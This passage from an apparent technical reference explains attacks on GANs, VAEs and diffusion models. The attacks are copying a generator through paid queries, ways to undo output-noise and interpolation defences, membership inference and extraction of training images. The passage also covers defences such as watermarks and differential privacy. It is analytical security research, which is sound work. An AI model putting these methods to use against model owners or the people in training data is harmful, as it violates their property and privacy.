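The earlier brightness example shows why. Picture a map with mean brightness on one axis and standard deviation on the other. The training images lie at (10, 2) and the target's images at (11, 1). With a single feature, FID is the squared straight-line distance between two points on this map, so its square root is an ordinary distance. A direct route is never longer than a detour, so the distance from the copy to the training data is at most the distance from the copy to the target plus the distance from the target to the training data. The square root of FID obeys the same rule with all 2,048 features:

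$$\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}(p_c,p_r)} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{FID}(p_c,p_g)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{FID}(p_g,p_r)}$$

For the PGGAN copy of the PGGAN face generator, this gives

$$\mathrm{FID}(p_c,p_r) \le (\sqrt{1.02}+\sqrt{3.40})^2 \approx 8.1$$

The same rule gives a lower limit of (√3.40 − √1.02)² ≈ 0.7, and the measured accuracy distance, 4.93, lies between the two limits. This calculation is this reference's own, based on Hu and Pang's figures. An attacker cannot measure the accuracy distance without the training data, but could use the rule to put an upper limit on it. The rule needs only the target model's FID against its training data, which owners often publish, and the fidelity distance, which the attacker can measure from the target's pictures.

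If the copy's error is at right angles to the target's, Pythagoras' theorem applies and the two FID scores add. With 2,048 features, this is only a rough guide. For the PGGAN face copy, the sum is 1.02 + 3.40 = 4.42, a little below the measured accuracy distance of 4.93. The accuracy distance is higher than the sum in seven of the eight rows, which suggests that copies tend to err in the same direction as their targets.

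The accuracy distance exceeds the sum most when an SNGAN copies an SNGAN, at 17.32 against 12.94 for faces and 30.04 against 21.48 for churches. When a PGGAN copies the same two targets, the distance is close to the sum, at 9.57 against 8.99 for faces and 14.56 against 14.93 for churches. Perhaps an SNGAN introduces the same flaws whatever it trains on, so copying one SNGAN with another introduces them twice, but eight copies are too few to be sure.

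### Fewer and more pictures

Hu and Pang also varied the number of pictures from 10,000 to 90,000, with the PGGAN face generator as the target. With 10,000, the SNGAN copy was more than 10 away from both the target and the photographs. Hu and Pang's preprint gives exact accuracy distances for the larger collections:

| Pictures collected | PGGAN copy | SNGAN copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4.93 | 9.29 |
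| 70,000 | 4.65 | 8.38 |
| 90,000 | 4.44 | 7.38 |

Hu and Pang conclude that extra queries bring smaller and smaller improvements. That holds for the PGGAN copy, which improved by 0.28 with the first 20,000 extra pictures and by 0.21 with the next 20,000. The SNGAN copy improved by 0.91 and then 1.00, so it had not levelled off. At 90,000 pictures it was slightly closer to the real photographs than the SNGAN trained on the photographs themselves, at 7.60. A gap that small could be chance, but an attacker limited to this design would still have gained little from owning the dataset.

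Hu and Pang estimate that the queries would cost from $13.50 for 10,000 pictures to $133.50 for 90,000. They assume the price of Google's Cloud Vision, which is $1.50 per 1,000 queries after a free first thousand. That service analyses pictures rather than generating them, so its price is only a stand-in, and the estimate leaves out the computing needed to train the copy. Even so, the cost is far less than that of collecting and cleaning 200,000 photographs.

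### Rare types become rarer

The copies' pictures are also less varied than the target's. Hu and Pang used Inception-v3's features to sort the CelebA photographs into 30 groups of similar pictures, then calculated each group's share of the total. They did the same for 50,000 pictures from the PGGAN target and from each copy. The largest groups made up a larger share of the target's pictures than of the photographs, and a still larger share of the copies' pictures. The smallest groups' shares shrank from the photographs to the target, and again from the target to the copies.

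Hu and Pang summarise these shifts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical. It was 0.00414 between the photographs and the target, 0.00183 between the target and its PGGAN copy, and 0.00910 between the photographs and the copy. If the copy's shifts were unrelated to the target's, the last figure would be close to the sum of the other two, 0.00597. It is much higher because the copy moved the shares further in the same direction as the target had.

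Chance accounts for some losses. If the target produces a certain kind of face once in 50,000 pictures on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that the attacker's 50,000 pictures contain none. But chance cannot explain why whole groups shrank, because a group with a 1 per cent share still supplies about 500 pictures, enough for the copy to learn from. GAN training itself seems to favour common types, and copying adds a second round of training.

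Research on models trained on generated data describes the same loss as one form of "model collapse". *Context Collapse* (2026) repeats a list of eight meanings of the term from earlier work. The closest to copying is "coverage collapse", in which a model still handles common cases but fails on rare ones. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), VAEs, diffusion models and language models all produce fewer rare cases when researchers retrain them on their own output. But *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) found that variety does not always shrink in models that write captions for images.

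*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that data from marginalised communities and speakers of less common languages is often rare, and so disappears first. A copied face generator would probably show fewer people from groups that were already scarce in the target's images.

A single copy corresponds to one round of retraining, while collapse research usually follows several. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied how errors build up when each new diffusion model trains on a share α of fresh real data and takes the rest from the previous model. If each round's error $\varepsilon_k^2$ is small, the total error after *N* rounds is roughly proportional to the following sum, apart from a constant offset:

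$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(1-\alpha)^{2(N-1-k)}\,\varepsilon_k^2$$

If half the data is fresh, an error made one round earlier counts at a quarter of its original size, and an error made two rounds earlier at a sixteenth. If only a tenth is fresh, the previous round's error still counts at 81 per cent. An attacker with no real photographs has α = 0, so earlier errors would count in full. This is an extrapolation, because the proof requires some fresh data, but it fits the table of copies, where the two errors roughly add.

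Real photographs help the attacker for the same reason. Hu and Pang's preprint reports that adding 10 per cent of CelebA, about 20,000 photographs, to the 50,000 generated pictures lowered the PGGAN copy's accuracy distance from 4.93 to 4.54, while adding another 20,000 generated pictures instead lowered it only to 4.65. With 30 per cent of CelebA, the distance fell to 3.78, close to the target's 3.40. Consistent with this, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites theoretical results showing that preventing collapse requires a non-negligible share of real data.

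Counting the images of each type can also miss a loss within a type. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained a small image generator six times on pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags making up a fifth of the real data. Each round used 72 real pictures and 56 generated ones, with noise added to the latent codes of the generated pictures. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags, those it recognised most confidently, had fallen to 57.4 per cent of their original share. Without the added noise, they fell to 81.9 per cent.

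The same problem could go unnoticed in Hu and Pang's 30 groups. A copy might produce the right number of faces with glasses but fewer convincing ones than the original GAN.

### From bedrooms to classrooms

A copied face generator makes only faces like the target's, so it has limited value to someone who wants other pictures. Hu and Pang therefore tested whether a copy is a useful starting point for a different generator. Their target was a StyleGAN model, one of the best image generators of its time, trained on 3 million photographs of bedrooms. It produced 256 by 256 pixel images and scored 2.65 against its training data.

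The attacker collected 50,000 bedroom images generated by StyleGAN and trained a PGGAN on them. The copy's fidelity distance was 4.12. Its accuracy distance was 6.97, close to 6.77, the sum of the copy's and the target's errors. The attack therefore also worked at a higher resolution and when the copy's architecture differed from the target's.

Hu and Pang then continued training the copy on photographs of other rooms, and compared it with a PGGAN trained on the same photographs from random weights:

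| New photographs | FID from random weights | FID from the copied bedroom generator |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 kitchens | 8.83 | 7.59 |
| 168,103 classrooms | 20.34 | 16.47 |

The copy helped with both datasets. Bedrooms, kitchens and classrooms all have walls, windows and furniture, so the copy had probably learned much of what the new generator needed. The classroom score was also better than the 20.36 that PGGAN's designers had reported for the same dataset.

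Still, the experiment doesn't show that the attacker needed to steal the model. The bedroom photographs are a public research dataset, and an attacker could have trained a PGGAN on 50,000 of them and continued from there. Hu and Pang compared starting from the copy only with starting from random weights, so any earlier training on pictures of rooms might have given the same gain. Stealing the model would matter more if the owner's photographs were private or hard to collect.

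### Changing the pictures to protect the model

A classifier's owner can hide the probabilities and return only labels, but a generator's owner has nothing similar to remove because the pictures are the product. Hu and Pang see limiting the number of queries as the only good way to keep a copy from resembling the target. Their defences instead try to keep the copy's output from resembling the training data, by giving customers pictures that represent that data less well. They tested six of these defences on the PGGAN face generator.

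Two of the defences change the latent codes:

- **Linear interpolation.** The service picks two of the customer's codes at random and returns pictures for nine points on the line between them. It repeats this until it has produced as many pictures as the customer asked for. A customer who requests 50,000 faces gets some 5,600 series in which one face gradually turns into another.
- **Semantic interpolation.** The owner first finds directions in the space of latent codes that correspond to 12 attributes, such as glasses, baldness or a smile. The service then moves each of the customer's codes along these directions and returns 12 edited versions of one face.

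The other four change the finished picture. The service can add random noise, blur the picture slightly with a filter, compress it as a JPEG, or add "adversarial" noise, a small change calculated to make an image classifier mistake the face for a goldfish.

All six defences increased the PGGAN copy's accuracy distance from the target. Random noise and semantic interpolation remained effective up to 90,000 queries, while the other four weakened as the attacker collected more images. Under every defence, the copies got closer to the target as the number of queries grew.

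Hu and Pang conclude that the defences do not harm picture quality, but their measurements are weak evidence for this. They used two automatic quality scores, NIQE and PIQE, where lower is better. NIQE was 18.87 for the original pictures and under every defence, so the changes apparently did not affect it. PIQE improved from 42.66 to 23.64 when the service added random noise. Noise is unlikely to make a face look better, so PIQE probably does not work well on such small pictures.

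Both scores also measure pictures one at a time, so they cannot detect a loss of variety. Under linear interpolation, an honest customer who wants 50,000 different faces gets long runs of near-duplicates. Under semantic interpolation, every requested face comes back bald in one version and with a moustache in another. Like the attacker, these customers don't get a fair sample of the generator's output.

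An attacker who knows about a defence can try to undo it. Hu and Pang acknowledge that an attacker may be able to remove noise, the strongest defence in their test. The attacker could remove it from the pictures before training, or from the copy's pictures afterwards. If the service adds fresh noise each time, the attacker could request the picture for the same code 16 times and average the results, which cuts the noise to a quarter.

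Linear interpolation looks even easier to defeat. Hu and Pang say it works as a defense because the pictures resemble one another and because a point between two random codes does not follow the distribution on which the target trained. A code halfway between two others is typically shorter than either. But PGGAN rescales codes to a fixed length, which removes this difference and leaves only the resemblance. To avoid the resemblance, an attacker could keep one picture from each series of nine. Collecting 50,000 usable pictures would then take 450,000 queries, or about $670 at the price Hu and Pang assumed. They did not test attackers who adapt in these ways.

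### Recognising a stolen GAN

Owners who cannot prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. *Privacy Attacks and Protection in Generative Models* (Hu, 2023) proposed a test that needs only 1,000 images from the suspect model. The test assumes that a stolen GAN keeps traces of its target that an independently trained GAN lacks.

The owner prepares the test in three steps:

1. Copy the target with Hu and Pang's attack.
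2. Train an independent GAN of the same design on similar photographs that the target never used.
3. Train a classifier to separate pictures by the target and its copy, labelled "stolen", from pictures by the independent GAN, labelled "honest". Hu used 400,000 pictures, half with each label.

The owner then runs the suspect's 1,000 pictures through the classifier. If it labels at least 90 per cent of them as stolen, the owner concludes that the suspect is a copy. The classifier has to stay secret, since an attacker who could query it might adjust the copy until it passed.

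Hu compared the test with two methods that mark the model in advance. In Ong and colleagues' method, the owner trains the generator to return a watermarked picture in response to secret latent codes. In Yu and colleagues' method, the owner puts a hidden fingerprint into all the training pictures, and the generator reproduces the fingerprint in its output. Both methods failed to identify GANs copied from the target's pictures. The watermark failed because an attacker who collects ordinary pictures never sends the secret codes, so the copy never trains on the watermark. Hu's test correctly identified these copies, including those that used a different design from the target.

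The test also worked when the attacker tried to hide the theft. It still detected the suspect's pictures after Hu added noise to them, blurred them or compressed them. When Hu stopped the copy's training early, while its pictures were still poor, the classifier labelled at least 98 per cent of them as stolen. Hu then made a copy of the copy and continued for four generations. The classifier remained almost 100 per cent confident, so the traces it relies on survive copying better than the rare faces do.

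False accusations are a more serious concern for a test like this. Hu tried it on two kinds of GAN that were not copies, one trained on different photographs from the target's and one trained on the same photographs but from a different random start. The test flagged neither as a copy. But both had the same design as the target, and an owner would need results from many more independent models before relying on the test in a dispute.

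The test failed when the attacker continued training the stolen model on new photographs. Hu retrained an exact copy of the target's weights on other faces, and the classifier then labelled only 40.1 per cent of the retrained copy's pictures as stolen. For a GAN copied through queries and then retrained, the figure was 28.0 per cent. Both were far below the 90 per cent threshold, and the watermark and fingerprint methods failed as well. Turning the bedroom generator into a classroom generator involved the same kind of retraining, but with photographs much less like the originals. Hu leaves open when a retrained copy stops being the owner's model.

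## What GANs, VAEs and diffusion models reveal about their training data

A generative model can reveal the distribution of its training data, such as how many faces in a collection wear glasses, and whether a particular record was included. Suppose a hospital trains a model on scans of patients with an eye disease. Anyone who can show that a person's scan was in the training set learns that the person has the disease.

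Generative models leak the shape of their training distribution because they are trained to match it. A GAN's generator gets a lower loss as its output distribution $p_g$ moves toward the data distribution $p_r$. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against an ideal discriminator, their original loss measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, apart from constants. A VAE maximises a lower bound on the probability it gives to the training images, and a diffusion model's loss falls as it gets better at recovering those images from noise. An owner therefore can't hide the distribution without making the model worse.

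Individual records leak because the training set is finite. The loss is an average over *N* training images, so during training $p_r$ amounts to *N* separate points. A generator that reproduced those *N* images at random would match it perfectly. Training normally stops well short of this, and the model also produces plausible new images. The closer a model comes to reproducing its training images, a fault known as overfitting, the easier it is to tell which images it was trained on.

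### Correcting the target's errors with its discriminator

The copies in the previous section imitated the target generator, including its errors. Hu and Pang's second attack, accuracy extraction, is designed to avoid those errors and match the training distribution instead. The attacker still queries the generator but also has the target's discriminator and 10 per cent of the training data, and uses them to discard images that the target generates too often.

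The ideal discriminator's formula, $D = p_r/(p_r+p_g)$, rearranges to give the ratio that the attack relies on:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_r(x)}{p_g(x)} = \frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}$$

An image with a ratio of 3 is three times as common in the training data as among the images the target generates. The attacker can calculate this ratio from the discriminator's output alone, without knowing either distribution.

Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method for turning samples from one distribution into samples from another, uses these ratios to decide which images to keep. The attacker holds one image *x* at a time, requests a new image *x′* from the generator, and switches to it with probability

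$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{r(x')}{r(x)}\right)$$

Suppose the attacker holds an image with *D* = 0.5, so its ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1. The new image has *D* = 0.25 and a ratio of 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The attacker draws a random number between 0 and 1 and switches only if the number is at most 1/3. If the attacker held the second image and the first were the new one, the formula would give 3, capped at 1, so the attacker would always switch.

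This restores the training data's proportions. If the generator makes both kinds of image equally often, the ratios imply that the first kind is three times as common in the training data. Switches from the first kind to the second succeed a third as often as switches back, so over many steps the attacker holds the first kind three times as often as the second.

Hu and Pang start each run with a real image. They then go through *K* generated images in turn, each of which may replace the current image, and keep the final image unless it is still the real one. They repeat this until they have 50,000 images, then train the copy on them. Each run takes *K* queries, so with *K* at 100 the attacker would need at least 5 million queries, which would cost about $7,500 at the price Hu and Pang assumed for their basic attack.

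The method can only choose among images the generator makes. It can raise the share of a rare type of face, but it can't bring back a type the generator has lost altogether.

The attack also needs a good discriminator. The PGGAN and SNGAN discriminators return a score rather than a probability, so Hu and Pang fit a logistic regression on the attacker's real images and an equal number of generated ones to convert scores into probabilities. The result is an estimate of how much more common a given score is among real images than among generated ones. Two images with the same score get the same estimate, even if one of them is much rarer in the training data.

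### How much the selection helps

Hu and Pang first tried the method on points in a plane. Their training data came from 25 small Gaussian clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and they called a generated point good if it lay within 0.2 of the centre of its cluster. Of 50,000 points taken directly from the generator, 94.15 per cent were good, compared with 95.64 per cent after selection. About 99.97 per cent of real points would pass the same test, so selection removed roughly a quarter of the difference between generated and real points.

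They also write that more queries bring more bad points. This is true of the number of bad points but not of their share, which is a fixed property of the generator. As evidence, they cite a fall in the share of good points from 94.36 per cent with 5,000 points to 94.15 per cent with 50,000, but that difference is within the chance variation for a sample of 5,000.

The results for pictures depended on the dataset. Hu and Pang report that selection lowered the copy's accuracy distance, most clearly when the target was an SNGAN. As with the basic attack, they also compared the share of pictures that fell into each of 30 groups of similar pictures. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the training data and a PGGAN copy of a PGGAN target. A lower value means the two are closer. The third row is in Hu and Pang's preprint but not in the published paper.

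| What the copy trained on | Faces | Churches |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 0.00910 | 0.01914 |
| Generated pictures, selected | 0.00817 | 0.01989 |
| Generated pictures and 10% of the real data | 0.00821 | 0.01695 |
| Selected pictures and 10% of the real data | 0.00753 | 0.01865 |

For faces, selection and real photographs each improved the copy, and combining them worked best. For churches, selection made the copy slightly worse, with or without real photographs. Hu and Pang describe the results on the two datasets as similar, but these numbers don't support that. An attacker who has some of the church photographs would get a slightly better copy without using the discriminator for selection.

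### Adding real photographs

Real photographs improved the copy in every case the preprint covers. The PGGAN copy in the previous section reached an accuracy distance of 3.78 with 30 per cent of CelebA. For an SNGAN copy of the same target, the distance fell from 9.29 to 8.16, 7.02 and 6.59 as the attacker added 10, 20 and 30 per cent. An SNGAN copying an SNGAN gained most, with the distance falling from 17.32 to 11.04 at 10 per cent and 7.89 at 30 per cent.

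Hu and Pang did not train a model on those photographs alone, so these figures don't show how much the generated pictures contributed. Thirty per cent of CelebA is about 60,000 photographs, more than the 50,000 generated pictures, and a PGGAN trained only on those photographs might have come close to 3.78.

The SNGAN results offer some indirect evidence that the stolen pictures mattered. The SNGAN copy trained on 30 per cent of the photographs and the PGGAN's pictures scored 6.59, better than the 7.60 of an SNGAN trained on all 202,599 photographs. The 60,000 photographs alone would be unlikely to beat the full collection, so the pictures from the stronger generator probably helped. The SNGAN that copied another SNGAN does not provide the same evidence, because its best score, 7.89, is slightly worse than 7.60.

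### Using a copy to find training records

Membership inference needs a score that tends to be higher for training records than for others. With a classifier, the attacker can often use the model's confidence, which is higher for images it was trained on. A generator doesn't return a confidence for an image the attacker supplies, so the attacker has to build a score.

*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2019) uses a discriminator to infer which images were in a GAN's training set. In its strongest attack, the attacker has the target GAN's own discriminator, which learned to give high scores to the training images. The attacker scores a pool of images with it and labels the *n* highest-scoring images as members, where *n* is the known size of the training set.

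An attacker without that discriminator can train another by copying the target. Hayes and colleagues trained a new GAN on images the target generated, much as Hu and Pang later did, but kept its discriminator instead of its generator. The new discriminator learns to score the target's images high and the copy's low. If the target has overfitted, the images it generates cluster around its training images, so the discriminator tends to score those training images high too, although it was never trained on them.

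Hayes and colleagues tested this on 13,233 faces, the 60,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 88,702 retinal scans. They trained the target model on a random tenth of the faces or photographs, or on the one-fifth of the scans that showed clear signs of diabetic eye disease. The table gives the share of correct guesses in the best attack of each kind.

| Attacker has | Faces | CIFAR-10 | Retinas |
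|---|---|---|---|
| Target's discriminator | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Target's pictures only | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Pictures and part of the data | 60% | 58% | 81% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The second row gives a partial answer to whether a copied model leaks information about its target's training data. On faces and photographs, the copy's discriminator revealed some information about which examples were in that data, though far less than the original discriminator did. Hayes and colleagues did not test whether the copy's generator leaks as well. A leak from the generator would matter more to the people in the training data, because a thief who publishes a copy would publish the generator.

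The third row, where the attacker knows 30 per cent of the training images and 30 per cent of the others, is weaker evidence than it looks. An attacker who listed the known members and did no better than before on the rest would find 58 per cent of the faces and 56 per cent of the photographs. If the score counts the known members, the extra knowledge barely helped the attacker identify the rest.

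The retina figures have a different problem. The target model was trained on scans of diseased eyes, and the 20 per cent baseline implies that the other scans, mostly of healthier eyes, served as non-members. An attacker with examples of both groups could reach 81 per cent by learning to recognise the disease. Without such examples, the attack did barely better than guessing.

The attack without extra knowledge also used about 1.6 million images from the target model, 32 times as many as Hu and Pang needed to copy a model.

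### Counting near neighbours

Hayes and colleagues also tried a simpler attack that averaged each record's distance to all the generated pictures, but it did no better than guessing. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, found that distance works if the attacker considers only the pictures very close to the record. Most generated pictures have nothing to do with a given record, so averaging over all of them obscures the few that do.

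Their Monte Carlo attack scores a record *x* by the share of *n* generated pictures $g_i$ that lie within a distance ε of it:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[d(g_i, x) \le \varepsilon\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Hilprecht and colleagues set ε to the median distance between a record and its nearest generated picture. Only half of the records then have any neighbours, so the attack amounts to labelling as training data the half that lie closest to a generated picture.

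The choice of distance matters a lot. For handwritten digits, the best distance first compressed each image to 40 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the main ways the images vary. For colour photographs, comparing the amounts of each colour was no better than guessing.

Hilprecht and colleagues gave the attacker 100 training records and 100 others to sort. Using a million images generated by a VAE trained on 6,000 handwritten digits, the attacker was right about 60 per cent of the records it identified as training records, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They then set an easier task, meant for a regulator who suspects that a company trained on a particular dataset. The regulator sees the two groups of 100 separately and only has to say which one the model was trained on. The same attack succeeded at this task in 99.75 per cent of trials.

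The improvement comes from averaging over many records, so a leak too small to expose one person can still show that a company used a whole dataset. Under pure guessing, the 100 highest-scoring records include 50 members on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. An attack that finds 60 on average is nearly three standard deviations above that, so members almost always form the majority, and a normal approximation gives a success rate of 99.7 per cent. For a GAN trained on pictures of clothing, the attack found only 51.6 members on average. The same approximation gives 68 per cent, close to the 70 per cent that Hilprecht and colleagues measured.

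Their second attack works only on VAEs and requires access to the encoder and decoder. The attacker encodes a record, decodes it, and measures the difference from the original, averaged over many random codes. Training reduces this difference for the training images, so they tend to be reconstructed more accurately. The table gives the success rates for groups of 100, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

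| Model and attack | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, near neighbours | 74.8% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| VAE, near neighbours | 99.8% | 90.0% | 72.5% |
| VAE, reconstruction | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |

### Searching for the code behind an image

An attacker who can choose latent codes can search for one that makes the generator reproduce a given record, rather than wait for a random sample to come close. In *Performing Co-Membership Attacks Against Deep Generative Models*, Liu, Li and Gao (2019) do this by training a small network *A* to map the record *x* to a code, so that the generated image *G(A(x))* is as close to *x* as possible. If the remaining error is small, the attacker concludes that *x* was a training image.

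Their attacker can also test several records together, knowing that either all or none of them were in the training set. This could apply to photographs from one phone, for example. A single network *A* then has to find codes for all *n* records, and the attacker uses the average error:

$$\min_A\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\|x_i - G(A(x_i))\right\|$$

Liu and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a random member gets a better score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. On a GAN trained on 800 handwritten digits, the attack reached an AUC of about 0.75 for single records, 0.82 to 0.85 for pairs, and 1.0 for groups of eight. On a GAN trained on clothing, groups of eight were at first harder than single records, with AUCs as low as 0.51, because one network had to fit eight pictures and needed more training. Increasing the training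 steps from 200 to 800 raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.80.

These attacks use the generator's weights to work out how to adjust *A*. Liu and colleagues describe a version that works without the weights by estimating each adjustment from extra queries, but they do not focus on it.

*GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compared attackers with different access to the same generators. The weakest attacker collects generated pictures and measures the distance from the record being tested to the nearest one. The next can also choose latent codes and improves them by trial and error. The strongest has the generator's weights and uses them to improve the codes directly. For the GANs trained on faces, AUC rose by at least 0.03 from the weakest attacker to the strongest. Choosing codes alone brought a clear gain, so a service that lets customers set the codes takes on more risk than one that only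 provides pictures.

Chen and colleagues also dealt with a weakness of every attack based on distance, which is that some images are easy for any generator to reproduce. A face against a plain background gets a small error whether or not it was in the training set. They therefore train a second, reference GAN on similar but separate data and subtract its error:

$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) = L_{\text{target}}(x) - L_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

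Suppose a plain face has an error of 0.2 on both the target and reference generators, while a face with a hat and a busy background has an error of 0.5 on the target and 0.7 on the reference. The plain face has the lower raw error, so it seems more likely to be the member. Subtracting the reference error gives 0 for the plain face and −0.2 for the face with the hat, which now seems more likely. This correction improved the attack against every GAN tested, at every level of access.

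They also found that all the GANs leaked more when the training set contained every photograph of certain people than when it was a random selection. With a random selection, the non-members include other photographs of the same people, which look much like the members.

### Why VAEs often leak more than GANs

VAEs were easier to attack than GANs in experiments by Hilprecht and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. For single pictures of clothing, Liu and colleagues' attack had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.71 against a GAN and at least 0.99 against a VAE trained on the same number of images.

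The difference in how the two models are trained may explain this. A VAE's loss includes the error on each training image, so the network has to find a code that rebuilds every one of them. A GAN's generator never receives the training images and learns only from the discriminator's scores for the images it generates. It can end up producing nothing like some of the training images, which leaves an attacker little evidence that they were used. The attacker's search for a code is also nearly the same task as the VAE encoder's, so training has already prepared the decoder for it.

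The attacker's level of access also explains part of the gap, because the reconstruction attack uses the VAE's encoder, which the owner need not publish. But VAEs also leaked more in the near-neighbour attack, which uses only generated images.

The pattern has exceptions. In Hayes and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, a hybrid of a GAN and a VAE leaked less than a plain GAN: 20 per cent of the attack's guesses were right for the hybrid, against 37 per cent for the GAN. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a similar hybrid was among the hardest models to attack from its pictures alone. It also made the worst pictures, with an FID of 53.08 against 14.86 for their PGGAN, and an attack that looks for close matches fails when the model can't reproduce any image closely.

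A GAN can retain information about its training data even when its pictures are poor. Hilprecht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 GAN produced pictures too blurry for any object to be recognisable, and they revealed almost nothing about individual records, but its discriminator identified members of the training set with 97.6 per cent accuracy. A GAN's relative safety therefore depends on the owner deleting the discriminator.

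All of these attacks on VAEs test membership, and none was designed to copy a VAE. Hilprecht and colleagues came closest when they repeated Hayes and colleagues' attack and trained a GAN on a million pictures from their VAE of handwritten digits. They found that the GAN's discriminator recognised members no better than chance, but they did not check how closely the GAN's pictures matched the VAE's. Hu and Pang's attack needs only pictures, so it should work on a VAE, but they tried it only on GANs.

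### Overfitting and the size of the training set

The experiments so far used small training sets, often on purpose. Hilprecht and colleagues trained on a tenth of each collection to provoke overfitting. With more data, their attacks on the VAE of handwritten digits weakened:

| Share of the 60,000 digits used | Near neighbours, single | Near neighbours, group | Reconstruction, single | Reconstruction, group |
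|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.9% | 99.8% | 70.1% | 100% |
| 20% | 57.1% | 94.8% | 62.2% | 100% |
| 40% | 50.8% | 57.5% | 57.4% | 98.5% |

At 24,000 digits, the attack that uses only pictures had almost stopped working, while the attack that uses the whole VAE could still recognise a group.

Attacks on other models also become less accurate as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues' weakest attacker reached an AUC above 0.95 when the GAN had trained on at most 512 faces, and did worse with more. Their strongest attacker remained effective up to 20,000 faces, 8,192 hospital records, and 2,048 records of people's movements around New York. The AUC of Liu and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.72 with 800 training images to 0.57 with more than 3,000.

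Longer training has the opposite effect. Hayes and colleagues tested their attacks on photographs of the ten people who appear most often in their face dataset. The strongest attack identified training images with 80 per cent accuracy after the GAN had trained on each image 100 times, and 98 per cent after 400 times. Liu and colleagues measured their attacker's error in reconstructing training images and new ones. The error on training images fell throughout training, while the error on new images began to rise again after hundreds of steps. A model owner who holds back some images could watch for that rise and stop training when it begins.

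Another remedy is dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and makes it harder for a network to memorise individual images. When Hilprecht and colleagues kept only half of the VAE's neurons active at each step instead of 90 per cent, the success rate of the near-neighbour attack on groups fell from 99.8 to 64.8 per cent. The reconstruction attack still succeeded 86 per cent of the time, and the pictures became blurrier.

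### Training images that diffusion models reproduce

For a finite training set, mathematicians can write down a diffusion model's best possible guess at the picture behind the noise. Given a noisy picture $x_t$, it is a weighted average of the training images $x_i$, with weights

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

A simple example has a training set of two "images", the numbers 1 and −1, and a noisy value of 0.5. When the noise is heavy, with $\bar\alpha_t$ = 0.1, the weights on 1 and −1 are 0.59 and 0.41, and the best guess at the original image is 0.17, a blend of the two. When the noise is light, with $\bar\alpha_t$ = 0.9, the weight on 1 is more than 10,000 times the weight on −1, and the best guess is almost exactly 1. A model that learned to make this best guess perfectly would generate only copies of its training images.

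Diffusion models sometimes generate near-copies of their training images. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures for each. Different starting noise should lead to different pictures, so they looked for captions that kept producing nearly the same one. Among the 175 million pictures, they found near-copies of 94 training images, using a strict numerical definition of a near-copy.

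Carlini and colleagues recovered training images for about one in 3,700 of the captions they tried. Those captions were the likeliest candidates, so most of the training set is probably much safer from this attack. They recovered more from smaller models, extracting 1,280 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images from 16 diffusion models that were each trained on half of the dataset. They concluded that diffusion models are much less private than GANs.

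Later work explains why most diffusion models still generate new images. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) found that a model starts to make good images before it starts to memorise. The training time needed to make good images stays about the same however large the training set is, but the time before memorisation begins grows in proportion to the number of images. With ten times as many images, a model can train for about ten times as long before it starts to memorise. But this result describes the training set as a whole. An image that appears hundreds of times in the set gets far more training than the others, so the model may memorise it sooner.

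Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2025) found in *CDI* that existing membership tests were also too weak to show reliably that a large diffusion model had trained on a particular image. When they combined evidence from a group of images with one owner, 70 images could be enough to show this with more than 99 per cent confidence. Hilprecht and colleagues' regulator benefited from the same kind of averaging. An artist with a large portfolio therefore has a better chance of proving that a large model used their work than a person with one photograph.

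### Training with differential privacy

Dropout and larger training sets make attacks harder but guarantee nothing. Differential privacy does give a guarantee, by limiting how much any single record can affect the trained model. Take two datasets *X* and *X′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

$$P[M(X)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(X')\in S] + \delta$$

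Here ε measures privacy loss and is unrelated to the distance in the near-neighbour attack. Leaving aside δ, a small allowance for failure, an ε of 1.5 means that adding a record makes any result at most 4.5 times as likely. An attacker who starts out 50 per cent sure that the record was in the training set can end up at most 82 per cent sure. At an ε of 10, the factor is about 22,000 and the limit is 99.995 per cent.

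The usual training method limits each record's effect on every training step and adds random noise. In a GAN, only the discriminator receives the training records, so adding noise to its training also protects the generator.

Hayes and colleagues tested a differentially private GAN on about 1,600 faces, against an attacker with access to the discriminator. The attack did no better than guessing at an ε of 1.5, but reached 85 per cent accuracy at 28.3. The generated images were very poor at any ε below 10, the range they considered acceptable for privacy.

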